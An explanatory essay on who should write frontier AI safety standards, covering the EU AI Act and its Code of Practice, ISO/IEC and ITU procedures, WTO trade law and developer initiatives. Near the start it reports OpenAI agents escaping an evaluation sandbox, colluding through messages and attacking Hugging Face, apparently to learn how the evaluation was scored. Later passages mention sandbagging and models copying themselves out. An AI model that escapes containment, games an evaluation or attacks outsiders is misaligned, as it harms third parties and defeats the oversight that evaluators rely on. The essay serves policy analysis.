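# Who should set safety standards for frontier AI: European and UN-linked bodies, national governments or the developers

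## What a safety standard is and how it gains force

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety standard for them is a published document on how developers should build, measure, test or guard such models, and it is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator gives it force. Standards for boilers, aircraft and tinned fish have existed for a long time and usually have an established committee to draft them, but frontier AI has no such committee. The European Union and its standards organisations, the UN and its agencies, national governments and the developers themselves each claim the role or have supporters who want them to fill it. The dispute is over which of them should be the default rule-setter, meaning the body whose text others adopt unless they have a reason to depart from it.

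The question of who should set safety standards became urgent in July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) left a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had nothing to do with the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In METR's view, the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. By September the developers were asking for common rules. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with its rivals Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create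 an AI standards body*, 2026). On 21 September it urged the United States to lead an effort on global technical standards (The Standard, *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts*, 2026). Two days later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, pressed the UN Security Council for global safety rules (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

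Nobody at that session settled who should write the standards. Leaders of some twenty countries and the President of the European Commission had just asked UN members to explore an international institution with the power to set standards, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. At the Security Council, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulatory body and told governments to build their own expertise. In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, and promised strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Under that wording, a ministry may write a standard itself or recognise one written by an international body, a European body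 or a developer. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

### Four kinds of standard

The word "standard" covers very different kinds of documents. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation, defined standards in *AI governance and standards* (2025) as documents that specify requirements, guidelines or characteristics of a product, service, process or system. For frontier AI, it helps to separate standards for vocabulary, test methods, management processes and performance thresholds, because a body well placed to write one of these may be poorly suited to write another.

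A vocabulary standard defines terms. The Paris signatories, for instance, saw value in aligning how they classify incidents. If one developer logs every time an agent leaves its sandbox (the closed environment for testing it) and another logs only the times an outsider suffers harm, nobody can add their figures together or use them to tell which model is safer.

Measurement and test-method standards specify how to measure or test something. To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, for example, the tester must decide which tools the model gets, how many attempts and how much computing time it may use, whether the developer's safeguards are on, and what counts as success. Two competent teams that make these decisions differently can publish results for the same model that look contradictory. Amodei asked the Security Council for common standards for testing models, and the Paris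 Declaration's signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format so that others can compare them.

A management-process standard covers how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known example for AI in general. For frontier developers, the closest equivalent is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which six American companies agreed with the White House in September 2026. The signatories commit to running internal controls on their models, empowering an internal team to apply them, engaging an external auditor and giving oversight to an independent committee of the board. In December they agreed to have an auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, as The Standard reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company could meet all these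 commitments on time, follow its own procedures and still release a dangerous model.

A performance threshold is a level that a model must reach or must not exceed. The leaders who signed the September call proposed an institution that would convene states once models cross certain capability thresholds. A hypothetical threshold might forbid developers to release any model that leaves its sandbox in more than one in 10,000 test runs.

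Setting that number involves a political choice about acceptable risk. Suppose that a model meets the invented threshold exactly, behaves in use as it did in the test, and runs a million times a day. It will then escape about a hundred times a day. Many people would accept that if nearly all escapes amounted to a stray web query. But if one in a thousand takes down a hospital's network, the threshold permits one such failure every ten days. Engineers can estimate each of these figures, and improve the estimates with better tests, but they cannot measure how many hospital failures a useful model is worth, or whether patients should bear that harm while customers and shareholders benefit. Altman conceded something close to this in New York when he said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that governments accountable to the public should help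 to shape them.

Technical and political work overlap. Whoever writes a test method also decides which dangers to test for and how hard testers should look for them, so a lenient test can weaken a strict threshold even if the threshold itself stays the same. *Small yards, big tents* (Kerry, 2024), an analysis of the standards system for the Brookings Institution, similarly describes AI standards as "socio-technical", unlike a standard for a machine part. The ICC complains that some participants use the drafting process to advance their own policy or trade interests. It also holds that references to standards can explain how to meet a regulation but cannot extend it or replace the role of governments. As a business federation, the ICC has its own interest in that principle. Applied to thresholds, though, the principle favours public authority, because if a standards committee may not add to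 the law, someone else must set the level of risk that the law tolerates.

### How a voluntary text comes to bind

Standards from the main international bodies are not binding by themselves. According to Kerry, governments can adopt or adapt them into law, and the main test of a standard's quality is whether the market takes it up. A standard can gain force in several ways, some of which don't require a legislature.

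The most direct way for a standard to gain force is citation in law. A statute can name a standard and require firms to follow it. If it names a particular edition, the law stays fixed as the technology changes, and updating it takes a new decision. If it names whatever edition is current, the committee that revises the standard is in effect revising the law, which makes the committee's membership a public matter. American states have so far taken a looser approach to frontier AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) counted three states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage the risks of their strongest models. In its federal blueprint, ARI (2026) proposed that every covered developer continue to write its own framework, which would have to meet minimum standards set by the federal government.

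European law gives standards force through a presumption of conformity. The legislature writes broad requirements, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations for a detailed text. If the Commission is satisfied with the text, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A firm that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A firm may use another method, but it must then show the regulator that its method meets the law. Given that choice, most firms follow the standard. The AI Act relies on this mechanism for high-risk systems. The ICC points out that a text from ISO or the engineers' association IEEE remains voluntary in Europe until the European bodies adopt it.

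Buyers can make a standard binding without legislation. A ministry or bank buying a model can require conformity with a standard in its tender, and the winning supplier is then bound by contract to conform. The supplier usually puts the same clause in contracts with its own suppliers. The ICC would like governments to buy in this way instead of writing their own requirements. A large enough customer can impose a standard on developers anywhere in the world, but only on those that want to sell to it.

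Liability can give a standard force after harm has occurred. When someone sues a developer for negligence, the court asks whether the developer took the care a reasonable developer would have taken, and it can compare the developer's conduct with a published standard. Insurers who cover that risk can make conformity a condition of the policy. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects audits under the White House accord to help courts distinguish recklessness from a blind spot in the best practice of the day. It also discusses the suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public commitment, which would make a voluntary promise binding without an AI statute. But following the industry's standard is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a classic American negligence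 case, an appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios even though few tugs carried them at the time. Courts would apply the same scrutiny to a standard that developers write for themselves.

Certification supports all of these routes. An auditor checks an organisation against the standard and issues a certificate, which a buyer, insurer or judge can then use instead of repeating the inspection. This is one form of conformity assessment, which means checking that a product or an organisation meets a standard. A certificate's value depends on the kind of standard behind it. A certificate for a management process covers the company's procedures but not what the model will do. Its value also depends on who approves the auditors, which is why the developers' planned body would reportedly certify outside auditors as well (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards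 Authority for Frontier AI*).

### Trade law and the sardine case

Trade law makes voluntary international standards the baseline from which governments must justify departures. The World Trade Organization's 1995 Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) restrains states from using product rules to shut out foreign goods. Under Article 2.4, a state that needs a technical regulation, which is a mandatory rule about a product, must use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for it if those standards exist "or their completion is imminent". The state may depart from them only where they would be an ineffective or inappropriate means of reaching a legitimate objective. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues an accepted objective, such as safety, and follows the international standard is rebuttably presumed not to create an unnecessary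 obstacle to trade. Article 5.4 imposes a duty similar to that in Article 2.4 for testing and certification procedures.

Much then depends on what counts as an international standard. The TBT Agreement contains no list of approved organisations. It defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2000 the committee that oversees the agreement added six principles for the drafting of such standards, and in 2020, as the WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* page records, members met to discuss whether they were still relevant. The principles are these:

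- transparency: outsiders can see the work programme and the drafts in time to comment;
- openness: membership is open to all WTO members' bodies without discrimination, at every stage;
- impartiality and consensus: the procedure favours no supplier, country or region and seeks to reconcile opposing views;
- effectiveness and relevance: the standard answers a real regulatory or market need and keeps up with the technology;
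- coherence: the body avoids duplicating or contradicting the work of others;
- the development dimension: poorer countries can take part in practice as well as on paper.

A standards body's openness affects whether the WTO treats its standards as international. In a later dispute, over dolphin-safe labels on tuna, the WTO Appellate Body examined a standard from a regional dolphin-conservation agreement that outside states could join only by invitation. It reversed the panel and held that this was not an international standard for the purposes of Article 2.4. By that reasoning, a body run by three American companies, or a club of like-minded governments, would struggle to produce an "international standard" in the WTO's sense, however good the text.

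A dispute over the labelling of sardines showed what Article 2.4 can do. In 1989 the European Communities, as the EU was then called in WTO cases, reserved the name "sardines" on preserved fish for *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the north-east Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru cans a related fish, *Sardinops sagax*, from the eastern Pacific. An international standard from the food-standards commission of two UN agencies, Codex Stan 94, had covered both species since 1978. It kept the plain name for *Sardina pilchardus* and let sellers market the other listed species as "X sardines", in line with the law and custom of the country of sale and in a way that does not mislead consumers, as 松下 (2003) explains in *ＥＣの鰯の表示*, a Japanese case note. The name "Peruvian sardines" would have met the Codex standard, but European law forbade it, and in March 2001 Peru requested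 consultations, the first step in a WTO complaint.

In *European Communities* (2002), the WTO Appellate Body found that the European rule was a technical regulation because it was mandatory and laid down a characteristic of the product. Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement covered the rule, although it was older than the agreement, because it was still in force. Codex Stan 94 was a relevant international standard, according to the summary of findings in *Trade Description of Sardines*, from the US trade representative's office. The Europeans had objected that Codex members never adopted it by consensus, but the Appellate Body held that the agreement's definition of a standard does not require consensus. InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, highlights this holding. The Appellate Body also found that the Europeans had not used the standard as a basis for their rule, because the rule banned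 what the standard allowed.

The remaining question was whether the exception applied. The Appellate Body put the burden of proof on Peru, which had to show that the Codex standard would serve Europe's aims of consumer protection, market transparency and fair competition. Peru succeeded, because shoppers can tell one fish from another when the tin names a country or species. The Europeans lost, and in 2003 they amended the regulation to allow names of the form "X sardines".

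The EU argued that only a small number of countries had approved the Codex standard and that it was already under review, Just Food reported in *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names*, but neither argument saved the regulation. This matters for AI because a government that stays out of drafting a standard may still have to justify departing from what others wrote. The Jean Monnet Program (2006) asks students in its teaching materials whether the ruling makes Codex standards binding in practice. The ruling comes close to doing so for a state without good evidence against the standard, but a state with such evidence remains free to depart from it.

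It is doubtful that these trade rules apply to frontier AI. The TBT Agreement covers goods and the related methods of production, but most customers reach a frontier model over a network and pay for its use, which looks like a service. Services come under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which imposes weaker obligations. In sectors that a state has agreed to open, adjudicators take account of the international standards the state applies, but no equivalent of Article 2.4 requires the state to adopt them. The TBT Agreement could apply to a model inside a robot or a medical device, because the device is a good. Downloaded model weights are harder to classify, because WTO members have never agreed whether digital products that cross a border electronically are goods or services. Enforcement has also weakened since the sardine case. The Appellate Body lost its quorum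 in December 2019, after the United States had blocked new appointments, and from then on a state that lost before a panel could stall the ruling by filing an appeal. For frontier models as companies now sell them, standards are more likely to gain force through domestic law, contracts and liability.

### The venues

Several of the standards bodies in Geneva and Brussels are independent of the UN and the EU, although public debate often treats them as arms of one or the other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency, but the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are independent associations of national standards bodies, only some of which belong to the state. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards, are private associations whose members include bodies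 from outside the EU, such as Britain's and Turkey's. The European Commission can request a standard from them and refuse to cite the result, but it has no vote on the text.

| Venue | Who belongs | Who votes | What gives the output force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, one per country | The national bodies, with one vote each | Adoption in national law, purchasing, contracts and certification |
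| ITU | Governments; companies and universities can join its technical work | Governments have the last word; companies take part in drafting and in approving many technical texts | Adoption by governments and network operators |
| IEEE Standards Association | Individual engineers and companies | The members who join the ballot on a given standard | Uptake in the market; citation by regulators |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies from the EU and neighbouring states | The national bodies, with votes weighted by country size | Citation in the Official Journal, which brings a presumption of conformity |
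| National governments | The state's own agencies, often with industry advisers | Legislators or officials | Statute, regulation and public purchasing |
| Proposed UN institution | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided; the leaders' call mentions standards and verification |
| Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at the outset | Not public | Not public; contracts and public promises are the obvious candidates |

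Standards bodies borrow from one another. ISO and IEC run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, and the European organisations often adopt ISO and IEC texts, sometimes with changes, as Kerry notes. The same company may send engineers to all of these committees. A text drafted in one venue can therefore gain legal force in another. A government that accepts a foreign draft can still decide for itself how much risk the draft should permit.

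## The case for European standards

The European Union already has a law that binds developers of frontier models, the AI Act of 2024, and a forty-page Code of Practice on how they can obey it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A system is a finished application, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a general-purpose model is one on which many such applications can be built. People who discuss "European AI standards" often confuse the two, although different groups write the detailed rules for each. CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards for high-risk systems at the Commission's request, while experts whom the Commission appointed wrote the Code of Practice for frontier models. A developer that builds a hiring tool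 on its own frontier model has to deal with both sets of rules.

### Harmonised standards for high-risk systems

High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example in hiring, policing or running a power grid. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set requirements for them on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements are worded broadly. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and nobody could test a hiring tool against that word alone. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail.

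The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to start drafting these standards in decision C(2023)3215, a year before the Act became law, and later revised the request. Delegates from national standards bodies negotiate the text in JTC 21, the two organisations' joint committee on AI. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the Official Journal, following it creates a presumption of conformity under Article 40, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. A company that follows a cited standard on logging, for example, still has to prove in some other way that its training data meet the Act's requirements.

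Under Article 41, the Commission can also adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a text that neglects fundamental rights. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity.

JTC 21's first finished standard under the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The standard covers Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. A provider must, for example, document its strategy for complying with the Act, its procedures for designing and testing the product, how it handles data, and who in the company is responsible for what. Since the citation, a provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply with that article, according to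 the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). JTC 21 could not simply adopt an existing standard. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared Article 17 with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and with ISO/IEC 42001, and found that neither contains an equivalent of the compliance strategy the Act requires.

EN 18286 changes very little for frontier models, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything." As a management-process standard, it can require the maker of a hiring tool to have a procedure for finding bias, but it does not set how much bias may remain. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are to follow, and legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 to leave time for them, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports. None of these standards covers the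 duties of companies that train general-purpose models.

Article 40 allows harmonised standards on those duties, with the same presumption of conformity, but the Commission does not appear to have requested any. Its 2023 request and the revision of that request both concern high-risk systems, and no request for general-purpose models is publicly known. Only a cited standard brings the presumption, and under Article 41, as adopted in 2024, the Commission may impose common specifications only after it has requested a standard and failed to get an adequate one. Until it makes a request, it can use neither instrument for frontier models.

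### One frontier model under the Code of Practice

Suppose that an American company trains a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, on 15 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text. Training takes roughly six arithmetical operations per parameter per token, so the total comes to

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

floating-point operations, or FLOP. Under Article 51, a model with "high-impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk, and the law presumes such capabilities once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. This model passes the mark a little over a quarter of the way through its training.

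The company then has two weeks to notify the Commission under Article 52. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject that argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It needs that power because the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough proxy for danger. A small model trained on laboratory protocols could help a poisoner more than a large one trained on novels.

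Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The article gives little detail on how to meet these duties. Until a harmonised standard exists, companies can rely on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which gives the detail in its Safety and Security chapter. The experts who led the drafting, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had nine months to complete it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, they call the Code a voluntary tool and the chapter "a way of complying"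 with the systemic-risk duties. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show the Commission that its own method is adequate.

If the company in the example signs, it writes a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce risk. It must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, gets an unredacted copy. The framework must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built.

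The company next identifies risks. The Code obliges it to examine four in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

It must also look for other risks, drawing on examples that include threats to public mental health and the concentration of power. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity.

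To judge whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. For cyberattacks, a hypothetical lower tier is "finds known flaws in a small office network" and a higher one is "breaks into a well-defended network unaided". At least one tier must be above what the model can do now. The company explains what safeguards each tier requires, adds a safety margin for errors in its tests, and goes ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and assess it again.

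The company sets the tiers itself, so a rival could place its own higher tier well above this one and still follow the same procedure. Of the four kinds of standard, the Code combines a management-process standard with parts of a test-method standard, and it leaves the performance threshold to each developer. The AI Office can contest a lax tier, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, but the Code contains no numerical threshold that the Office could hold the company to.

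The requirements for testing are stricter. Evaluators must try to bring out everything the model can do, using tools and techniques at least as good as those of the people who might misuse it. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what an attacker could get from the model by removing them. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

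Outsiders must test the model too, and they may not depend on the company financially or answer to its managers. A company may skip this outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or than one that was on sale before July 2025 and that there is no reason to think unsafe. This exception matters little at the frontier, where each new model is usually more capable than the last. A company may also skip the evaluation if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception matters more, since few organisations can test a frontier model for, say, help with biological weapons. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access for further research. It may not retaliate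 against those who keep to the rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

The Code's security requirements protect the model's parameters from theft. At a minimum, a company must plan for malicious insiders and for attacks by about ten experienced outside professionals with several months, up to a million euros and no prior access. It must plan for a hostile state only if it expects one to attack. The Code counts AI models among the insiders, and the protections it lists include sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out. It also named "colluding" with other AI models as a possible source of risk, a year before OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had signed the Code and put its agents in a sandbox, but they got out. The Code doesn't specify a test of how well a sandbox holds.

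A company should give the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases a model, though it can get up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and files an interim version. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It also contains all relevant evaluation results with at least five random samples from each test, the outside evaluators' reports, and an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months. It reports serious incidents to the AI Office within days. The company publishes only a summary of its framework and report, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove commercial secrets from what it publishes.

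### The argument for a European default

Supporters of European standards first cite their democratic origin. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI uses by risk, and Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models. So elected representatives and national governments decided that frontier developers have a duty to the public to assess systemic risk. Neither an ISO committee nor a body run by three companies has that kind of mandate.

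CEN-CENELEC also argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice". The presumption of conformity makes this a real advantage for high-risk systems. For frontier models it is mostly still a prospect, because the Code brings no such presumption. But a binding law backs the Code, companies that break that law face fines, and a regulator receives the documents.

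The size of the EU market is another argument for European standards. About 450 million people live in the EU, and the Act applies to anyone who sells there. Companies often adopt European rules everywhere because making separate products for separate markets costs more, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect". Frontier models fit this pattern fairly well. A model's parameters are the same in every country, so a company that has evaluated it for Europe doesn't need to repeat the work elsewhere. Safeguards spread less reliably, since a company can switch off a filter for customers outside Europe or release the model later in Europe.

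Commission officials openly connect standards with power. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice* reports that Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president for industrial strategy, made a similar point about standards in general in October 2026. He said that those who set standards shape the technologies and markets of tomorrow, and that Europe must keep setting them instead of following standards designed elsewhere. Europeans have good reason to want that influence, but it is a poor reason for anyone else to let them set the standards.

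The most persuasive argument for outsiders is that the European Code exists and is detailed. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards such as ISO 31000. The companies' frameworks addressed dangers specific to frontier AI but often failed to explain why thresholds were set where they were, or how test results translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. The international standards handled such questions systematically but were not written with frontier AI in mind. The Code fills much of this gap. Its signatories must justify their risk tiers, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and bring in outside evaluators, whom the risk-management standards seldom mention.

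Ziosi and colleagues count the Code among several "valuable blueprints" but do not propose it as the world's default. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but anyone can check the comparison against the documents. A rival standard-setter would probably save time by starting from the European text.

### Private committees and public law

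CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and some of their decisions are political. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* (2026) gives automated discrimination as an example. The AI Act requires providers to look for bias, but someone has to decide how to measure it. For a hiring tool, that decision influences how much unequal treatment the law will tolerate in practice.

Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists in Amsterdam, describe this as a dilemma of delegation, in which the EU wants the committees' expertise but also wants to keep control of the choices. They conclude from policy documents, events and ten research interviews that the Commission has intervened in the drafting of AI standards to an exceptional degree, and that its staff have joined working-group discussions, above all on fundamental rights. Most of their informants would speak only off the record, so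 outsiders cannot verify every detail, but Hennessy and Mügge note that the EU itself admits to interfering. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard or fall back on common specifications. These powers partly answer the objection. But a standard owes part of its authority to the independent experts who agreed on it, and Hennessy and Mügge warn that heavy steering could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole.

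Public participation is a weaker answer. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, took part in the work on EN 18286 from the beginning. But outsiders still find it hard to follow what happens in the committees. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, called for more openness in the drafting (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

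In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard written by a private organisation, because such a standard forms part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard and supervised the work, and publication of the reference in the Official Journal gave the standard its legal effects. The standard covered crushed stone of the kind used under the floors of a Dublin youth centre. When the centre's floors and ceilings cracked, the builder blamed pyrite in the stone and sued the supplier, and Ireland's Supreme Court referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Court added that the presumption of conformity existed to help goods move freely between countries and did not bind a national judge deciding whether the stone was fit for its purpose under the contract. A provider of a high-risk AI system may likewise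 find that complying with EN 18286 satisfies the regulator but leaves an injured customer's contract claim open.

If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them without paying. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards organisations that sell them. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because citizens need to know the rules that they and others must follow. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed to write free access into legislation and set up online repositories.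 About 3,650 harmonised standards would become free to read, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile*. Parliament and the Council have yet to consider the proposal, and the standards organisations would have to replace the income from sales.

The objection about private committees applies differently to frontier models, because the Code is free online and no standards committee wrote it. The Commission neither requested nor cited it as a harmonised standard, so it is uncertain whether the reasoning in *James Elliott* would extend to it. Developers draw up their own tiers, and so make the most political choice, the level of acceptable risk. Anyone who objects to engineers from national standards bodies making such choices has more reason to object when the company that profits from the release makes them. Defenders can correctly reply that the AI Office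 has the legal power to reject a tier, but this reply would be stronger if the Office or the legislature published minimum levels of its own.

### Models from outside Europe

The EU can regulate what companies sell in Europe, wherever they are based, just as other governments regulate their own markets. That includes frontier models, even though most come from the United States or China, whose citizens had no vote on the AI Act. The Europeans lost the sardine case because their rule departed from an existing international standard without good evidence against that standard, but no comparable standard for frontier models exists yet. The Code also allows for one, since its signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects.

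The Code requires companies to send the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, except where the national security laws that apply to them, including foreign laws, require redactions. An American or Chinese developer could therefore have to withhold the results of tests on weapons design, for example. The exception makes it easier for foreign companies to take part, but it could leave European officials without the evidence on some of the gravest risks.

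The complaint has more force when Europe sets the default rules for the world. A Kenyan or Brazilian user of the same model gets whatever protection the European rules give and has no say in them. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI is sometimes cited as a solution, but it sets no technical standards, so it gives developers no test to run and no threshold to meet. It binds states, which undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in 2024 and states outside Europe can join; the United States was among the first to sign.

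### The cost to firms

Companies complain that European rules are expensive and rigid. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA that "rigid, prescriptive regimes like the EU AI Act struggle to keep pace". Bologa expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard, EN 18286, because the ISO certificate impresses customers around the world and the European standard gives legal protection in Europe. She writes that large companies can manage both, but small vendors may struggle to pay for the consultants and auditors.

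That concern applies mainly to high-risk systems, where the provider may be a firm of thirty people selling software to hospitals. The Commission replies that a common standard saves each firm from devising its own proof of compliance, and it estimates that its October reforms would save companies about 300 million euros a year, Gândul reports. That estimate covers products ranging from toys to batteries.

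A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has usually spent millions of dollars on computing alone, so a few weeks of evaluation and a risk committee add comparatively little to its costs. The Code lets smaller companies file less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. As chips get cheaper, though, more small companies will cross a fixed threshold, and the Commission will have to raise the threshold or accept that it covers models well behind the frontier.

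The Code is also fairly flexible. It mostly obliges companies to use the "state of the art", which changes as research advances, and it recognises other methods that achieve equal or better safety. But this means a company cannot always tell what the regulator will accept. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addressed who inside a company should oversee, manage, monitor and check systemic risk, and included a detailed checklist. A large developer has lawyers to work through such guidance, but a start-up that has just crossed the threshold may need the checklist more than the flexibility.

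## The case for the ITU, ISO and IEC

A developer that sells the same model in Brussels, Singapore and São Paulo would rather follow one standard than three. The ITU, ISO and IEC, all based in Geneva, already write worldwide standards for most other industries. ISO covers fields from food safety to health care, the IEC covers electrical and electronic equipment, and the ITU covers telecommunications. ISO and the IEC do most of their AI work in a joint subcommittee, SC 42, which first met in April 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

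### How a draft becomes a standard

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as BSI for Britain and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi, reports 45 participating members and 25 observers. Companies have no seats, but their engineers join the committees of national bodies, which can send them to SC 42's working groups as experts.

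A standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national body. It becomes a project if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and at least five of them promise to supply experts. A working group then writes a working draft and, once satisfied, sends it to the whole committee for comment. The experts revise it until nobody maintains a serious objection. ISO calls this consensus, which doesn't require unanimity.

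The draft then goes to a national ballot. All the national bodies in ISO and the IEC, including those outside SC 42, have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, not counting abstentions. Suppose that all 45 participating members vote, 32 for and 13 against. The draft meets the first condition with 71 per cent in favour, but if nobody else votes, it fails the second because 29 per cent of the votes are against. If another 20 national bodies vote and only two of them oppose it, the negative share falls to 15 out of 65, or 23 per cent, and the draft passes. No single country can veto a draft, though more than a quarter of the voters together can block it. If the experts make technical changes after the ballot, the national bodies vote once more before ISO and the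 IEC publish the standard.

According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee of SC 42, an advisory group took up the idea of a management standard for AI in October 2019, and SC 42 approved a study justifying the standard in April 2020 and a project plan that October. ISO and the IEC published the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023.

ITU has 194 member governments, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also belong. A company that joins one of ITU's sectors pays a fee, attends meetings under its own name and can submit drafts. ITU calls its standards Recommendations. Only governments can approve those with consequences for policy or regulation, and a single government can block one by opposing it at the approval meeting. Most technical standards go through a quicker process, in which ITU posts the draft for four weeks and approves it if neither governments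 nor companies send substantive comments.

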